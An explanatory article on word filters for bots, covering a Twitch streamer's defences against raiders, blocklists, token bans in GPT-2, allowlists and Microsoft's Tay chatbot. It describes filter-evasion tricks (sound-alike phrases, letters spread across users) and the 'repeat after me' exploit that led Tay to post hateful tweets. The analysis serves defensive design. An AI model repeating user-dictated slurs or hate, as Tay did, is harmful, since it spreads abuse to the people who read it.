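Next, the raiders repeated ordinary, correctly spelled words, among them the name of a chocolate bar, that sound like the slur when a voice says them over and over. Nichols added these words to his list, so viewers could no longer mention the chocolate bar even once. A rule against using the same word twice in a row might have worked better. The rotated word and the chocolate bar both depended on repetition, so the rule would have stopped both tricks within a single message without banning either word. It would also have blocked harmless repetition such as "ha ha ha".

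### Matching sounds

The raiders then combined innocent words that sound like the slur when spoken together, just as "let us" sounds like "lettuce". Removing the spaces gives "letus", which doesn't match "lettuce". The banana read some of these combinations aloud, and Nichols told Kotaku he was lucky that Twitch's staff had not noticed.

He had reason to worry about how words sound. Twitch banned the streamer Pink Ward for 30 days for a slur, although he insisted that he had said "yikers", according to The Daily Dot's *Twitch star Pink Ward banned for 30 days for saying N-word*. A streamer whose machine says something ambiguous can at least show the written text, but Twitch may not accept that as a defence.

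Nichols concluded that he could not list every combination in advance. He wrote a filter that converts each word on his list into its basic sounds, does the same to each incoming message, and looks for the first in the second. Kotaku does not say which conversion he used. A simple one works as follows:

1. Drop the vowels.
2. Write letters that can make the same sound in the same way. For example, a "c" before "e" becomes S.
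3. Reduce double consonants to one.

"Lettuce" becomes LTS. Soundex and Metaphone, two widely used methods, also drop most vowels. This makes the code tolerant of misspellings and of different accents, but also of words that sound quite different:

| Message | Code | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| lettuce | LTS | Blocked |
| letiss | LTS | Blocked, though nobody listed this spelling |
| let us dance | LTSDNS | Blocked, because it sounds like the listed word |
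| lots of rain | LTSFRN | Blocked by mistake |
| late summer | LTSMR | Blocked by mistake once the spaces are gone |
| lentils | LNTLS | Allowed |

Short codes cause most of the mistakes. Suppose that the code distinguishes 15 consonants, all equally common, and that a message of about a dozen words has 30 of them. A run of three consonants can then start in 28 places. If the list has 50 words with three consonants each, there are 28 × 50 = 1,400 chances of an accidental match, and the probability that at least one occurs is

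1 − (1 − 1/15³)¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.34

About a third of harmless messages would be silenced. If the listed words had four consonants each, the figure would be about 3%. Keeping the vowels in the code would also reduce mistakes, but attackers could then get through by changing a vowel slightly.

The usual remedy is a second list of harmless words that the filter lets through. Drupal's *Phonetic filter*, an add-on for a website publishing system, has such a list for words that sound like forbidden ones. Ecosyste.ms' *Obscenity* describes a filter that lets programmers exempt whole phrases, though the filter's documentation calls it "far from perfect". A talking banana can safely exempt "lots", which nobody will hear as "lettuce", but exempting "let us" would reopen the gap that Nichols was trying to close. On a bot that only posts text, "let us" would be harmless, and a phonetic filter would block messages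 for a resemblance that no reader would notice.

Ideally, the filter would check the sounds that the voice is going to make. Many speech programs first convert text into a sequence of sounds, and an operator who can access that sequence does not need to guess the sounds from the spelling. What a character says can differ from the text on the screen, as happened with Nintendo's cartoon characters, called Miis. According to Spilled.gg's *Northernlion’s Mii dodges Nintendo’s text filter*, the filter replaced a swear word in a streamer's catchphrase with asterisks, but the character still said the word aloud. This happened because the software stores the text and the pronunciation separately.

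### Letters from several users

In a last attempt, the raiders each typed one letter, so that the banana spelled out the slur over several messages. A filter that checks messages one at a time could not have found the slur, because no single message was offensive.

Nichols added code to stop this as well, but Kotaku gives no details of it. One way to do it is to join the last few messages the banana has read out to the new one and run the same search on the combined text. If six people have sent the letters L, E, T, T, U and C, the program blocks a seventh message of E. But by then the audience has heard six of the seven letters and can guess the last. The program may also block an innocent message because of what somebody else typed before it, such as when one viewer finishes a sentence with "let" and the next begins with "us".

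Refusing all one-letter messages would be simpler. It would stop the spelling at the first letter, but it would also block replies such as "K" for "OK". The attackers could still send two or three letters at a time, so a careful operator would combine both methods.

### The finished filter

Put together, the steps that Nichols described form a pipeline, in which a message has to pass every check before the banana reads it out. Kotaku's account leaves the exact order open, but a program could run them like this:

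1. Save the original message in the log.
2. Remove accents.
3. Search for listed words, including the made-up spellings and the sound-alikes that the raiders used.
4. Remove the spaces and search again.
5. Convert the message with its spaces into sounds, and search for the sounds of listed words.
6. Do the same with the version that has no spaces.
7. Check whether the message completes a listed word begun in earlier messages.
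8. If nothing has matched, read the message aloud.

The program has to keep several versions of each message, because each step removes information that another step needs. Without the spaces, for example, it can no longer tell "as she" from a listed word.

An operator also has to decide what happens after a match. Streamer.bot, a tool for live streamers, can either cut the bad word out of the message or drop the whole message. Dropping the message is safer, because a program that cuts "lettuce" out of "letlettucetuce" and doesn't check again leaves "lettuce".

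### How well it worked

Nichols told Kotaku that the raiders had not got past the filter since the end of March, though they still tried from time to time before getting bored. He thought it might be the best filter on Twitch, but said he did not know. Hackaday wrote that the robot could reject all attempts at racism. Nobody appears to have tested the filter independently. The absence of another ban is weak evidence that the filter works, since Twitch's staff had already missed the sound-alike phrases. Nichols still listened to the banana in case something got through.

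His method also catches only words that are on the list or that look or sound like them. A Hackaday reader pointed out that people can make extremely racist remarks in perfectly proper words. The lines from *Mein Kampf* would have passed most of these checks, and the filter would probably have stopped one only by accident. Even a sentence that isn't hateful can get a bot into trouble. In *Chat bot banned from being "underage"*, the developer Megabro5000 describes a bot that listened to Twitch streams and typed what it heard into the chat. He had built several filters for offensive terms, but when a streamer said "I'm 12 years old", the bot repeated it, and a few minutes later Twitch permanently banned its account for being underage.

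After a wave of hate raids, in which attackers flood a streamer's chat with abuse, Twitch admitted to "a vulnerability in our proactive filters" and updated them, PC Gamer reported in *After a flood of 'hate-raiding', Twitch responds to calls to do more*. Shukla (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited Twitch's AutoMod filter and found "large gaps" in its abilities, particularly when the meaning of a message depended on context. A streamer who lets a machine read out the chat therefore cannot rely on Twitch's filters alone.

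Nichols objected to the ban. "The content I was banned for was never produced by me," he said, and he compared the banana to a mirror that showed how toxic Twitch's users could be. The Daily Dot reported that Twitch also banned a streamer called Alfie for 24 hours because of a viewer's racist text-to-speech message, which apparently played while he was out of the room. Nichols had taken precautions, and the raiders were trying to get him banned, so the punishment gave them what they wanted. But he had left a machine that repeats strangers' words running all night, with a crowd of new viewers and nobody there to switch it off. Twitch's rules make streamers responsible for what viewers contribute, and he would have avoided the strike if the program had stopped speaking when he went to bed.

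Other streamers asked Nichols for his code, and he told Kotaku that he would release it after some final changes. A reader commenting on Hackaday's article was still asking where to find it. Publishing the code would have saved others a lot of work, but it would also have let attackers test messages on their own computers until one got through. Nichols could have limited that risk by releasing the program without his word list.

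## Banned-word lists and allowed-word lists

Nichols had to write the list for the banana's filter himself, but bot makers can also use someone else's. In September 2013 Darius Kazemi, who made @TwoHeadlines, published the list he used for his own Twitter bots. He had been copying the same file of bad words from one bot to the next, so he turned it into wordfilter, a small program that anyone could install.

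In *New npm package for bot-makers*, Kazemi (2013) says he worried about what a bot might say if it uses found text or random dictionary words. A bot that inserts users' words into its sentences can run the package's check on them, but some of those words come from people trying to get past it.

### Words that Kazemi would not say

Kazemi's rule of thumb is that his bots shouldn't say anything he wouldn't say himself. He lists racist, sexist and ableist terms, which he calls "words of oppression", and leaves out ordinary swearing because he doesn't object to it. Other people can suggest additions, but he warns that he may refuse. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, describes the list as ten times as long as the comedian George Carlin's list of seven words you can never say on television, or about 70 entries. It includes milder words such as "idiot", "crazy" and "lunatic".

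To check a sentence, wordfilter searches it for every listed word, ignoring capitalization, and reports a match even if the letters are only part of a longer word. If "lettuce" were on the list, the program would also block "lettucehead". Kazemi chose this method because people constantly form new slang by joining words together and he couldn't keep up. As a result, wordfilter also blocks harmless words that contain a listed word, such as "homogenous" and "Pakistan". Veale gives the name of the English town of Scunthorpe as another example.

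Kazemi was willing to lose these words, just as he accepted losing good jokes on @TwoHeadlines. The loss matters more if the bot is answering someone who has just said she comes from Pakistan. The documentation for *wordfilter*, which Kazemi publishes on GitHub as dariusk, describes functions for adding and removing words but none for exempting a longer word that contains a listed one. To let the bot mention Pakistan, an operator would have to remove the slur from the list or write the exemption himself.

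Kazemi's taste also left a gap in the list. Veale points out that wordfilter would pass a sentence of the form "all [ethnicity] are [vulgarity]". The name of an ethnic group is not a slur, and Kazemi deliberately left the vulgarity off the list. This gap is serious for a bot that reuses strangers' words, because an attacker might type exactly such a sentence.

Lists also go out of date. Snyk's *wordfilter vulnerabilities*, a page by a software security company, reports 232 downloads a week and no pull requests or changes to issues in the previous month. Substring matching helps an old list catch new compounds of old slurs, but it can't catch entirely new insults.

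### Longer lists

Cristyn Howard's bot tweeted poems from several centuries, and one poem contained a racial slur. She deleted the tweet and began checking poems against a list of slurs she had written. As Howard explains in *Poem Bot*, she could only list English slurs, so at first she allowed the bot to tweet only in English. Later she switched to a public list, "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", which covers several languages. This list suits her bot badly because it includes swear words, which she doesn't mind in a poem, and she doubts that it contains all the common slurs.

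The mismatch is unsurprising, because the list was originally made to keep embarrassing words out of a search engine's suggestions. There is good reason not to suggest "sex" to someone who has typed two letters, but a poetry bot that can't use the word will lose a lot of harmless poems.

In 2016, a year after #MakeItHappy, Coca-Cola used a much stricter list in an app that invited people to add cheerful text to an animated picture. According to Veale, the writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app and found that it rejected words such as "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the rejected words were offensive by themselves, but many could have formed part of a racist insult or an attack on the company. Bogost's test also shows that keeping a list secret helps little, because anyone who can submit words and see which ones fail can reconstruct it, unless the operator limits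 the number of attempts.

Developers who try to correct such errors often create others. The change log of the Obscenity filter on Yarn, a service for distributing software, records an exception for "kung-fu" in July 2024. That January, the developers had stopped deleting non-letter characters before matching. This fixed a class of "egregious false negatives", meaning bad words that the filter had missed, but the developers admit in the log that it also made the filter worse in another respect.

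Even a long blocklist can miss a bot's most offensive sentences. Veale's bot @ReadMeLikeABot recommended books using comparisons it had collected from the internet. Its blocklist stopped one recommendation because it contained the word "rape", but let the bot say that it "only became as emotional as a woman" after reading *Hamlet*, and that it used to be as charming as a photo album of the Holocaust. Neither Twitter nor its users complained about these two, so opinions differ on how bad they were. Banning "Holocaust" would have stopped the second, but also every serious recommendation of a book about the Holocaust, and banning "woman" would block too many harmless sentences to be practical.

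Veale would rather have a language model judge the whole sentence. He asked ChatGPT about several of these examples, and it explained the sexist stereotype in the first and called the second potentially insensitive, which no word list could do. But he tried only a handful of texts, nearly all of them provocative, and some of his questions already raised the possibility of offence. His examples therefore don't show how often the model would object to a harmless sentence.

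### Banning words while a model writes

Kazemi's program checks a sentence after the bot has composed it. With a language model, an operator can intervene earlier, because the model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, used this to ban the words on the "Dirty, Naughty" list from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The ban works as follows:

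1. Before the model starts, the program converts each listed word into its sequence of tokens.
2. While the model writes, the program checks whether the next token could complete one of these sequences.
3. If so, it sets the probability of that token to zero.
4. It scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to one again, and the model continues.

If "lettuce" consisted of the tokens "lett" and "uce", the model could still write "lett" and continue with "ers", but never with "uce".

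The fourth step explains much of the method's weakness. For example, if the model gives a listed insult a probability of 40% after "You are such a", an unlisted insult 30% and "friend" 30%, banning the listed insult raises the other two to 50% each. The chance of an insult falls only from 70% to 50%, even though the ban removed the most likely one.

To measure the effect, Gehman and colleagues collected about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had GPT-2 continue each first half 25 times. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic (abusive or hateful), and counted those scoring at least 0.5 as toxic. The table gives the probability that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. The last column is for a version of GPT-2 they had trained further on about 150,000 documents with very low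 toxicity scores.

| Beginning of the text | GPT-2 | With banned words | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 27% | 9% |
| Non-toxic | 48% | 43% | 23% |
| Toxic | 88% | 81% | 59% |

The ban reduced toxicity slightly in every case, but further training reduced it far more. Even with the ban in place, an attacker who used a toxic beginning and had 25 attempts would have succeeded four times out of five. If all toxic beginnings were equally likely to produce toxic text, these results would mean that a single continuation was toxic about 8% of the time without the ban and 6% with it.

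The test probably overstated how much the ban helped. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers rely too heavily on swear words and slurs, so they tend to score hostile sentences without such words too low. A person reading the same continuations might have seen even less improvement.

Another method, PPLM, did better, with 49% for toxic beginnings. It uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text. However, the researchers generated only 10 continuations per beginning with PPLM instead of 25, so it had fewer chances to fail. They generated fewer because each one took 14 seconds instead of 0.2, which is longer than most people would wait for a chatbot's reply.

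A ban is more useful against simple repetition. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was more likely to swear when the prompt contained swearing, although the correlation was weak (0.17). If a user types a listed slur, the ban stops the model from repeating it in that form. This is more reliable than an instruction in the prompt not to use the word, which the model may not follow. But the ban covers only the listed tokens, and a misspelling is usually made up of different tokens.

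These figures are out of date because companies now train chat models to avoid offensive replies. The rates would probably be lower today both with and without a ban, and nobody can tell from GPT-2 how much a list would still help. Recent research has focused on steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), steering made GPT-2 and Google's Gemma less toxic, and in some settings it did better than earlier methods. In one test, the steered Gemma was asked about the history of a swear word and still gave an answer that named the word, which a ban would have prevented.

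Steering a model away from toxic text can also make it less fluent. *GAPS* (2026) measures this loss in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, two families of small models, and proposes a way to reduce toxicity by the same amount while losing less fluency.

### Whose text a list removes

Developers also use blocklists to remove offensive text from data before training. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), the worst output of models trained on blocklist-cleaned data was more offensive than that of models trained on data cleaned with a different filter, which measures how likely a language model is to continue a document with a hostile phrase. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) still describes word filtering as a common but brittle first step.

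*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence on the drawbacks of such a list. It examines C4, a collection of web pages that Google used to train its T5 model. C4's makers discarded every page that contained any word from the "Dirty, Naughty" list. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the collection without this step and compared the two versions.

The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages, reducing them from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the text, which shrank from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens. The discarded pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule that rejects a whole text for a single word rejects long texts more often.

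Much of what the list removed was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages into 50 groups by topic, and only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a small sample of these and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. They judged the majority to be offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

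The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets assigned the dialects, so the exact percentages are uncertain for longer web pages, but errors in assigning dialects are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. Part of the reason may be that the list contains a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves, and the list removes pages containing it regardless of who is speaking. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists at all to build such collections.

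A chatbot with the same list would reject a much smaller share of messages, because messages are short. If one word in 5,000 of harmless text is on the list, a 430-word page has an 8% chance of containing at least one listed word, and a ten-word message has only a 0.2% chance. But a group that uses listed words seven times as often would still be blocked about seven times as often, and the bot would seem to ignore its members for no reason.

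How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the bot does next. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa that collects possible replies from several generators, removes offensive ones with a classifier, and chooses the best of the rest. Wrongly removing a harmless reply matters as little here as it would for TorfsBot, because the bot can use another. But if an operator applies the same filter to the user's message, the bot has no other message to answer, so it has to ignore the person or change the subject.

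### An obscene sentence made of approved words

An operator can list the permitted words instead of endlessly searching for bad ones. This allowlist blocks every other word, including misspellings, new insults and slurs in languages the operator doesn't speak. It also blocks most names and words specific to any topic the operator didn't think of.

The company Knowledge Adventure tried this in the 1990s for KA-Worlds, an online world meant to connect children in hospitals. Randy Farmer, who had worked on early online worlds, tells the story in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007). Disney had asked his company for advice on HercWorld, a game for children. Disney's standard for the game was "No kid will be harassed, even if they don't know they are being harassed."

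Someone at the meeting suggested letting children build sentences from a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager, who had worked at Knowledge Adventure, replied that KA-Worlds had already tried it. The developers had spent several weeks on menus that offered only basic grammar and harmless nouns such as cars and animals. Within minutes of trying them, a 14-year-old boy had written, "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny."

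Farmer wrote this about eleven years later and was repeating someone else's anecdote, so he or his source may have improved the wording. The argument doesn't depend on the quotation being exact, because readers can see that every word in it is harmless.

The obscenity comes from how the words are combined. Readers take whatever nouns fill the gaps in "Stick my … up your …" to mean body parts. If the developers had removed "giraffe", the boy would have picked another animal. If they had removed "stick", he could have used "put" or "push", and after a few more deletions the children would have had too few verbs to talk about anything.

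Nor could the developers have checked all the sentences in advance. Suppose the menus offer 20 verbs for this sentence, 30 adjectives in each of two places and 50 nouns in each of two places. That makes

20 × 30 × 30 × 50 × 50 = 45,000,000

sentences of this one pattern. Someone who read one a second for eight hours a day would need more than four years.

TorfsBot also has a closed vocabulary, but its program combines the words, so an attacker can only influence the result, whereas the boy could build exactly the sentence he wanted. An allowlist is therefore much weaker if users choose both the words and their order. It is stronger if they supply one word in a sentence the bot's maker has written, as with AlbertoBot's food, because the maker can read the sentence with each permitted word in it.

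### Allowing whole sentences

Disney gave up on HercWorld, but later asked Farmer's company to build a chat for Zoog Disney, its television programmes for older children. This time users could only choose from dozens of complete sentences, and one of the project managers called it "Chatless Chat". Disney ran it for about six months, and Farmer doubts it was ever very popular.

In 2002 Disney reused the idea in the online game Toontown and called it SpeedChat. Players chose a subject from a menu and then a sentence. Some sentences, such as "I need to find …", had a blank that the game filled with the name of an object the player was looking for, so players could not add words of their own.

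A list of allowed sentences solves the giraffe problem, because a person can read a few hundred sentences in an afternoon. But it restricts only what players say, so they can still communicate in other ways. Toontown let two players chat freely if they exchanged a secret code, which Disney expected them to do in person. Players soon found a way to pass the code inside the game. One player invited the other to his virtual house, arranged the furniture or pictures in the shape of a number, and waited for the other to say "Okay" before forming the next.

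A bot that uses only approved sentences can still produce an offensive post if it puts them next to a picture a user has uploaded. Users who can choose the order of the sentences could also spell out an offensive word with the first letter of each sentence.

Approving whole sentences does not prevent the yea-sayer effect either. *CASPR* (Basu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes another Alexa chatbot, with some conversations written by hand. When discussing travel, it may ask "Do you like to travel?" and continue with "Good. My favorite place is Italy." This is fine after most answers, but not if the user has just said he would travel more if there were fewer foreigners. CASPR handles off-topic answers separately, but this one is about travel. The makers would also have to check the user's answers, or write replies that don't approve of anything.

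Later in the same conversation, CASPR asks which country the user would like to visit and tries to pick the name out of the answer. An allowlist works well for a bot that repeats such a name, because its maker can list all of the roughly 200 countries, and none of their names would make a sentence about holidays insulting.

### What each list guarantees

| List | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
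|---|---|---|
| Blocklist for finished text | No listed word appears in the form that the program searches for | Unlisted words and spellings, and hateful statements in ordinary words |
| Word ban during generation | The model never completes a listed sequence of tokens | The same, including the unlisted insult that replaces a banned one |
| Allowlist of words | No other word appears | Offensive combinations of permitted words |
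| Allowlist of sentences | No sentence appears that the maker has not approved | A bad match with the user's message, and anything users can convey by other means |

A list's guarantees hold only if every piece of text passes through it, including usernames and any text the program alters after the first check. The guarantees also cover only the words themselves, whose meanings can change. "Snowflake" was safe for a children's chat long before it became a political insult, so even an allowlist needs occasional review.

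An operator can use different lists for different parts of a bot. For a slot that users fill, an allowlist is usually worth the loss of variety, because strangers control what goes in. For sentences that the bot composes from its own corpus, a blocklist like Kazemi's has few drawbacks and stops the most obvious accidents. An allowlist would defeat the purpose of a bot meant to repeat whatever people say, like the banana, so its operator has to accept that some offensive messages will get through.

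## Microsoft's Tay

Nichols's banana used only its viewers' words. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on 23 March 2016, had a corpus that its developers said they had cleaned, but it also repeated what users typed. Microsoft has said little about how Tay worked, so there isn't enough evidence to show that it learned racism from the internet, although it became the standard example of a chatbot that did.

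### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay imitated an American woman aged 18 to 24 and chatted with people on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) traces its technology to XiaoIce, a popular Microsoft chatbot in China. Tay told jokes, played games and commented on photos users sent.

The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users of 4chan's politics board started a thread about Tay at 11:00 and spent hours provoking it, but showed no sign of knowing how it worked. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by accident that if a message began with "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever followed. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on the board.

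Tay's tweets praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust, called for genocide and insulted the game designer Zoe Quinn. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) includes the example of Tay captioning a user's photo of a Nazi leader "swag alert". A word filter would not have blocked that caption, because the photo made it offensive.

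eWeek reported that Tay signed off just after midnight, after posting more than 96,000 tweets. If the blog's times are in the same time zone, the bot ran for about seven hours after the instructions appeared. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and blocked users who had provoked them.

Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had filtered and stress-tested Tay, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

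Tay came back online on 30 March because Microsoft, by its own account, had accidentally activated it during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of its more than 200,000 followers (Fortune, 2016). Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that this was an automatic reply to people who wrote too often, and that Tay had sent it to itself and kept answering. Microsoft took Tay offline again and released a successor, Zo, that December.

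### The "repeat after me" command

*Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) pointed out at the time that Lee did not describe the vulnerability. CNN identified it as the repeat command, which is the obvious candidate, but Microsoft's statement does not confirm this. The word "coordinated" is only partly right. People on 4chan shared instructions, but anyone who had read them could then act alone and get an offensive tweet with one message.

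Tay also posted some offensive tweets without the command. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had typed, while some of the weirder ones came unprompted. Nobody outside Microsoft can work out what proportion were copied, because the company deleted so many tweets. Screenshots are poor evidence because whoever took one could leave out the preceding message.

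Exploring Possibility Space found one complete exchange without the command. In a reply about the comedian Ricky Gervais, Tay connected him with Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. The blogger noted that the same sentence structure could have produced a harmless remark about Jesus and Christianity. Tay seems to have put related words into a sentence pattern, much as TorfsBot does. A program that works this way can produce an offensive remark without learning it from a racist user.

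Wikipedia's *Tay (bot)* (2020) says it is not publicly known whether Microsoft's programmers built the command in or Tay picked up the behaviour some other way. Jezebel's *How Microsoft’s teen Twitter bot turned into a racist nightmare* calls it built-in but gives no evidence. The blogger guessed that it was a rule left over from early development, because a chatbot would not normally carry out orders, and he later found similar rules for an older chatbot called ALICE. His guess is plausible, but he had not seen Tay's code and said he might be wrong. The difference matters for prevention because a programmer can find a written rule by reading the code and delete it, whereas learned behaviour only shows up in testing.

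### Whether Tay learned racism

Rivas and colleagues state as fact that Tay added the phrases it repeated to its vocabulary. If so, Tay could later have used a phrase dictated by one user in a reply to another. The blogger made the same claim in the first version of his post, but withdrew it after he searched for examples and found none. Tay seemed to repeat each phrase once, and people then spread it by retweeting it or posting screenshots.

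Rivas and colleagues also write that Tay went from calling humans "super cool" to hating everybody "in minutes", but the times they give for those two tweets are more than 12 hours apart. Tay was also replying to a different person in each tweet, so the tweets may show only that it gave different replies to different messages.

Rivas and colleagues cite Neff and Nagy for the claim that Tay stored its conversations and retrained itself on each new one. But Neff and Nagy describe a program that stores conversations, searches them and ranks possible answers. Reusing stored conversations in this way needs no retraining. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought "learning" was the wrong word for what he called "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words" in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft's Offensive Chatbot*. He was also judging from outside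 the company.

Even if Tay stored users' words, it is unclear which users it would have repeated them to. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. If it kept a separate record for each user, it would mostly have repeated abuse to the user who wrote it.

Microsoft could settle the question by searching its logs for a phrase that one user supplied and Tay later used, unprompted, with another. A developer who commented on Hacker News, a technology forum, did this for his own bot, which had become racist a day or two after he activated it. He traced the change to a single vitriolic user. Months later, the bot was much less racist but still made occasional racist remarks. His account is anecdotal, but this kind of evidence is missing from the Tay story. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on retraining chatbots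 with abusive conversations.

Echo and recombination are enough to explain the tweets that people have traced. Tay may also have learned something, but one day of tweets from a bot with a repeat command is weak evidence that it did.

### Why cleaning the data did not help

Microsoft said on Tay's website that the chatbot's main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". According to CNN, the filtering did not seem to apply to what Tay picked up after its release. This explains the tweets better than BetaNews's conclusion that the team had prepared the data badly.

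When a user dictates a sentence, the program copies it from the message to the tweet without consulting the corpus, so removing every hateful sentence from Microsoft's data would not have changed the result. Cleaning the data helps more with sentences that the bot composes itself, but the Gervais reply shows that it does not always work there either, because a bot that can chat about history must have the word "Hitler" in its vocabulary and can then use it inappropriately.

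Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* said the developers had clearly included no filter on Tay's words. Lee wrote that they had done "a lot of filtering". Both may be right, because Tay had prepared answers for some topics, and such answers protect a bot only on the subjects they cover. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* gives the example of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. Tay also gave nearly identical replies condemning Gamergate, a harassment campaign whose targets included Quinn, although some reporters suspected that staff had added these replies during the day.

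### Fixes proposed at the time

In the same article, Hammond listed four "obvious fixes" that others had suggested: a list of terms to avoid, no learning from a single user, no public statements based on newly learned material, and a human moderator.

Microsoft could have covered every route by checking each finished tweet against a list of banned terms, though this would have caught only the listed words. According to WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016), chatbots usually block words such as "Hitler" and "genocide". Such a block would have stopped much of what Tay posted, including the Gervais reply, but not "feminism is cancer", which DW's *A racist machine* quotes.

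A rule against learning from a single user stops a lone attacker, such as the one on Hacker News, from exploiting storage or retraining. It does not prevent echo, which needs only one message. It is also weak against users who coordinate on a message board. If Tay had accepted a phrase only after five accounts had used it, 4chan users could easily have found five people to do so.

If Microsoft had barred Tay from using newly learned material in public posts, it would have closed the storage and retraining routes on Twitter, but not in private chats on Kik. It would also have closed the echo route if text that a user had just typed counted as newly learned. Every public tweet would then have had to come from the cleaned corpus, much like TorfsBot's replies. That would have made Tay safer, but less responsive to the people it was supposed to entertain.

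Human moderation covers every route if a moderator reads each tweet before it appears. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. If checking a tweet takes five seconds, keeping up would take at least nine people reading without a break. Microsoft could have afforded that for a day, or could have made Tay post less.

Hammond objected that all four fixes would make the bot appear smarter without making it smarter, because "Tay simply had no idea what it was saying". This is true, but it matters less to an operator than Hammond suggests. A slur offends people and breaks a platform's rules whether or not the program understands it, so a filter that blocks the slur is still useful.

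Hammond himself proposed giving the bot just enough knowledge to recognise when someone was manipulating it. He has performed improvised comedy for about 20 years, and he compared Tay's users to the drunk guest who shouts obscene suggestions from the back of the room. A performer can work the suggestion in harmlessly or pretend to have heard a different one. He thought Tay should tell such users that it knew what they were doing, and should name the person who had supplied any newly learned "fact" it used in a public tweet. He expected the shame to stop even the nastiest attacks.

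Recognising the manipulation would have been an easy way to stop users from making Tay repeat their words, because a program can detect "repeat after me" without interpreting the rest of the message. A leading question about Hitler is much harder to tell from a sincere one, and Hammond did not say how a program would do it. Shame is unlikely to deter people who post anonymously and collect screenshots as trophies, and they might enjoy a scolding from the chatbot. Naming the source would at least have shown other readers whose words they were reading, but the bot would still have published them.

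Hammond's list does not include removing the repeat command, though that would have completely stopped users from making Tay echo their words. Exploring Possibility Space blamed Microsoft's quality control for failing to find and remove the command before launch.

### Who was to blame

In its first statement, Microsoft blamed "a coordinated effort by some users". Lee also mentioned the attackers in his apology, but accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, credited the company for this, although she thought it should have known better because other developers already worked to a higher standard. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, the maker of @ReadMeLikeABot, who by her account had told a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his Twitter bots did not understand agency.

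Neff and Nagy examined 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that reflected the ugliness of its users, a view close to Nichols's defence of his banana as a mirror. Others saw it as a threat and a sign that technology was out of control. Neff and Nagy find both views unsatisfying, since the first blames only the users and the second blames the machine instead of the people who made it. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for behaviour that comes from people and software together. The term describes how Tay's tweets came about, but not who should have prevented them.

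Some of the critics they quote were more direct. Quinn wrote that designers who don't ask how somebody could use their product to hurt people have failed. Sinders called Tay's racism a design flaw and pointed to Twitter's history of harassment, especially of women. XiaoIce had run in China without a comparable scandal, which Vanian attributed to censorship of the Chinese internet. If he was right, Microsoft could learn little from XiaoIce's record about how a similar bot would fare on Twitter.

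Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky make the most detailed case against Microsoft in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017). They argue that software that changes as it interacts with people always has this kind of vulnerability. Its developers can't predict exactly what it will do, but they can predict that it will do something unexpected, so ignorance is no excuse. The three had warned in 2008 that the makers of such programs share responsibility for the harm the programs cause. They regard human monitoring during the first 24 hours as the minimum, and say it would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public, though that is true only if the monitors approve tweets before they are posted.

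Their argument assumes that learning caused Tay's offensive tweets. If most of the worst tweets came from a repeat command, Tay is a poor example of the dangers specific to learning software, because a fixed program with the same command would have posted the same sentences. The case against Microsoft would be stronger, though, because a developer can test a fixed command far more easily than predict what a program will learn.

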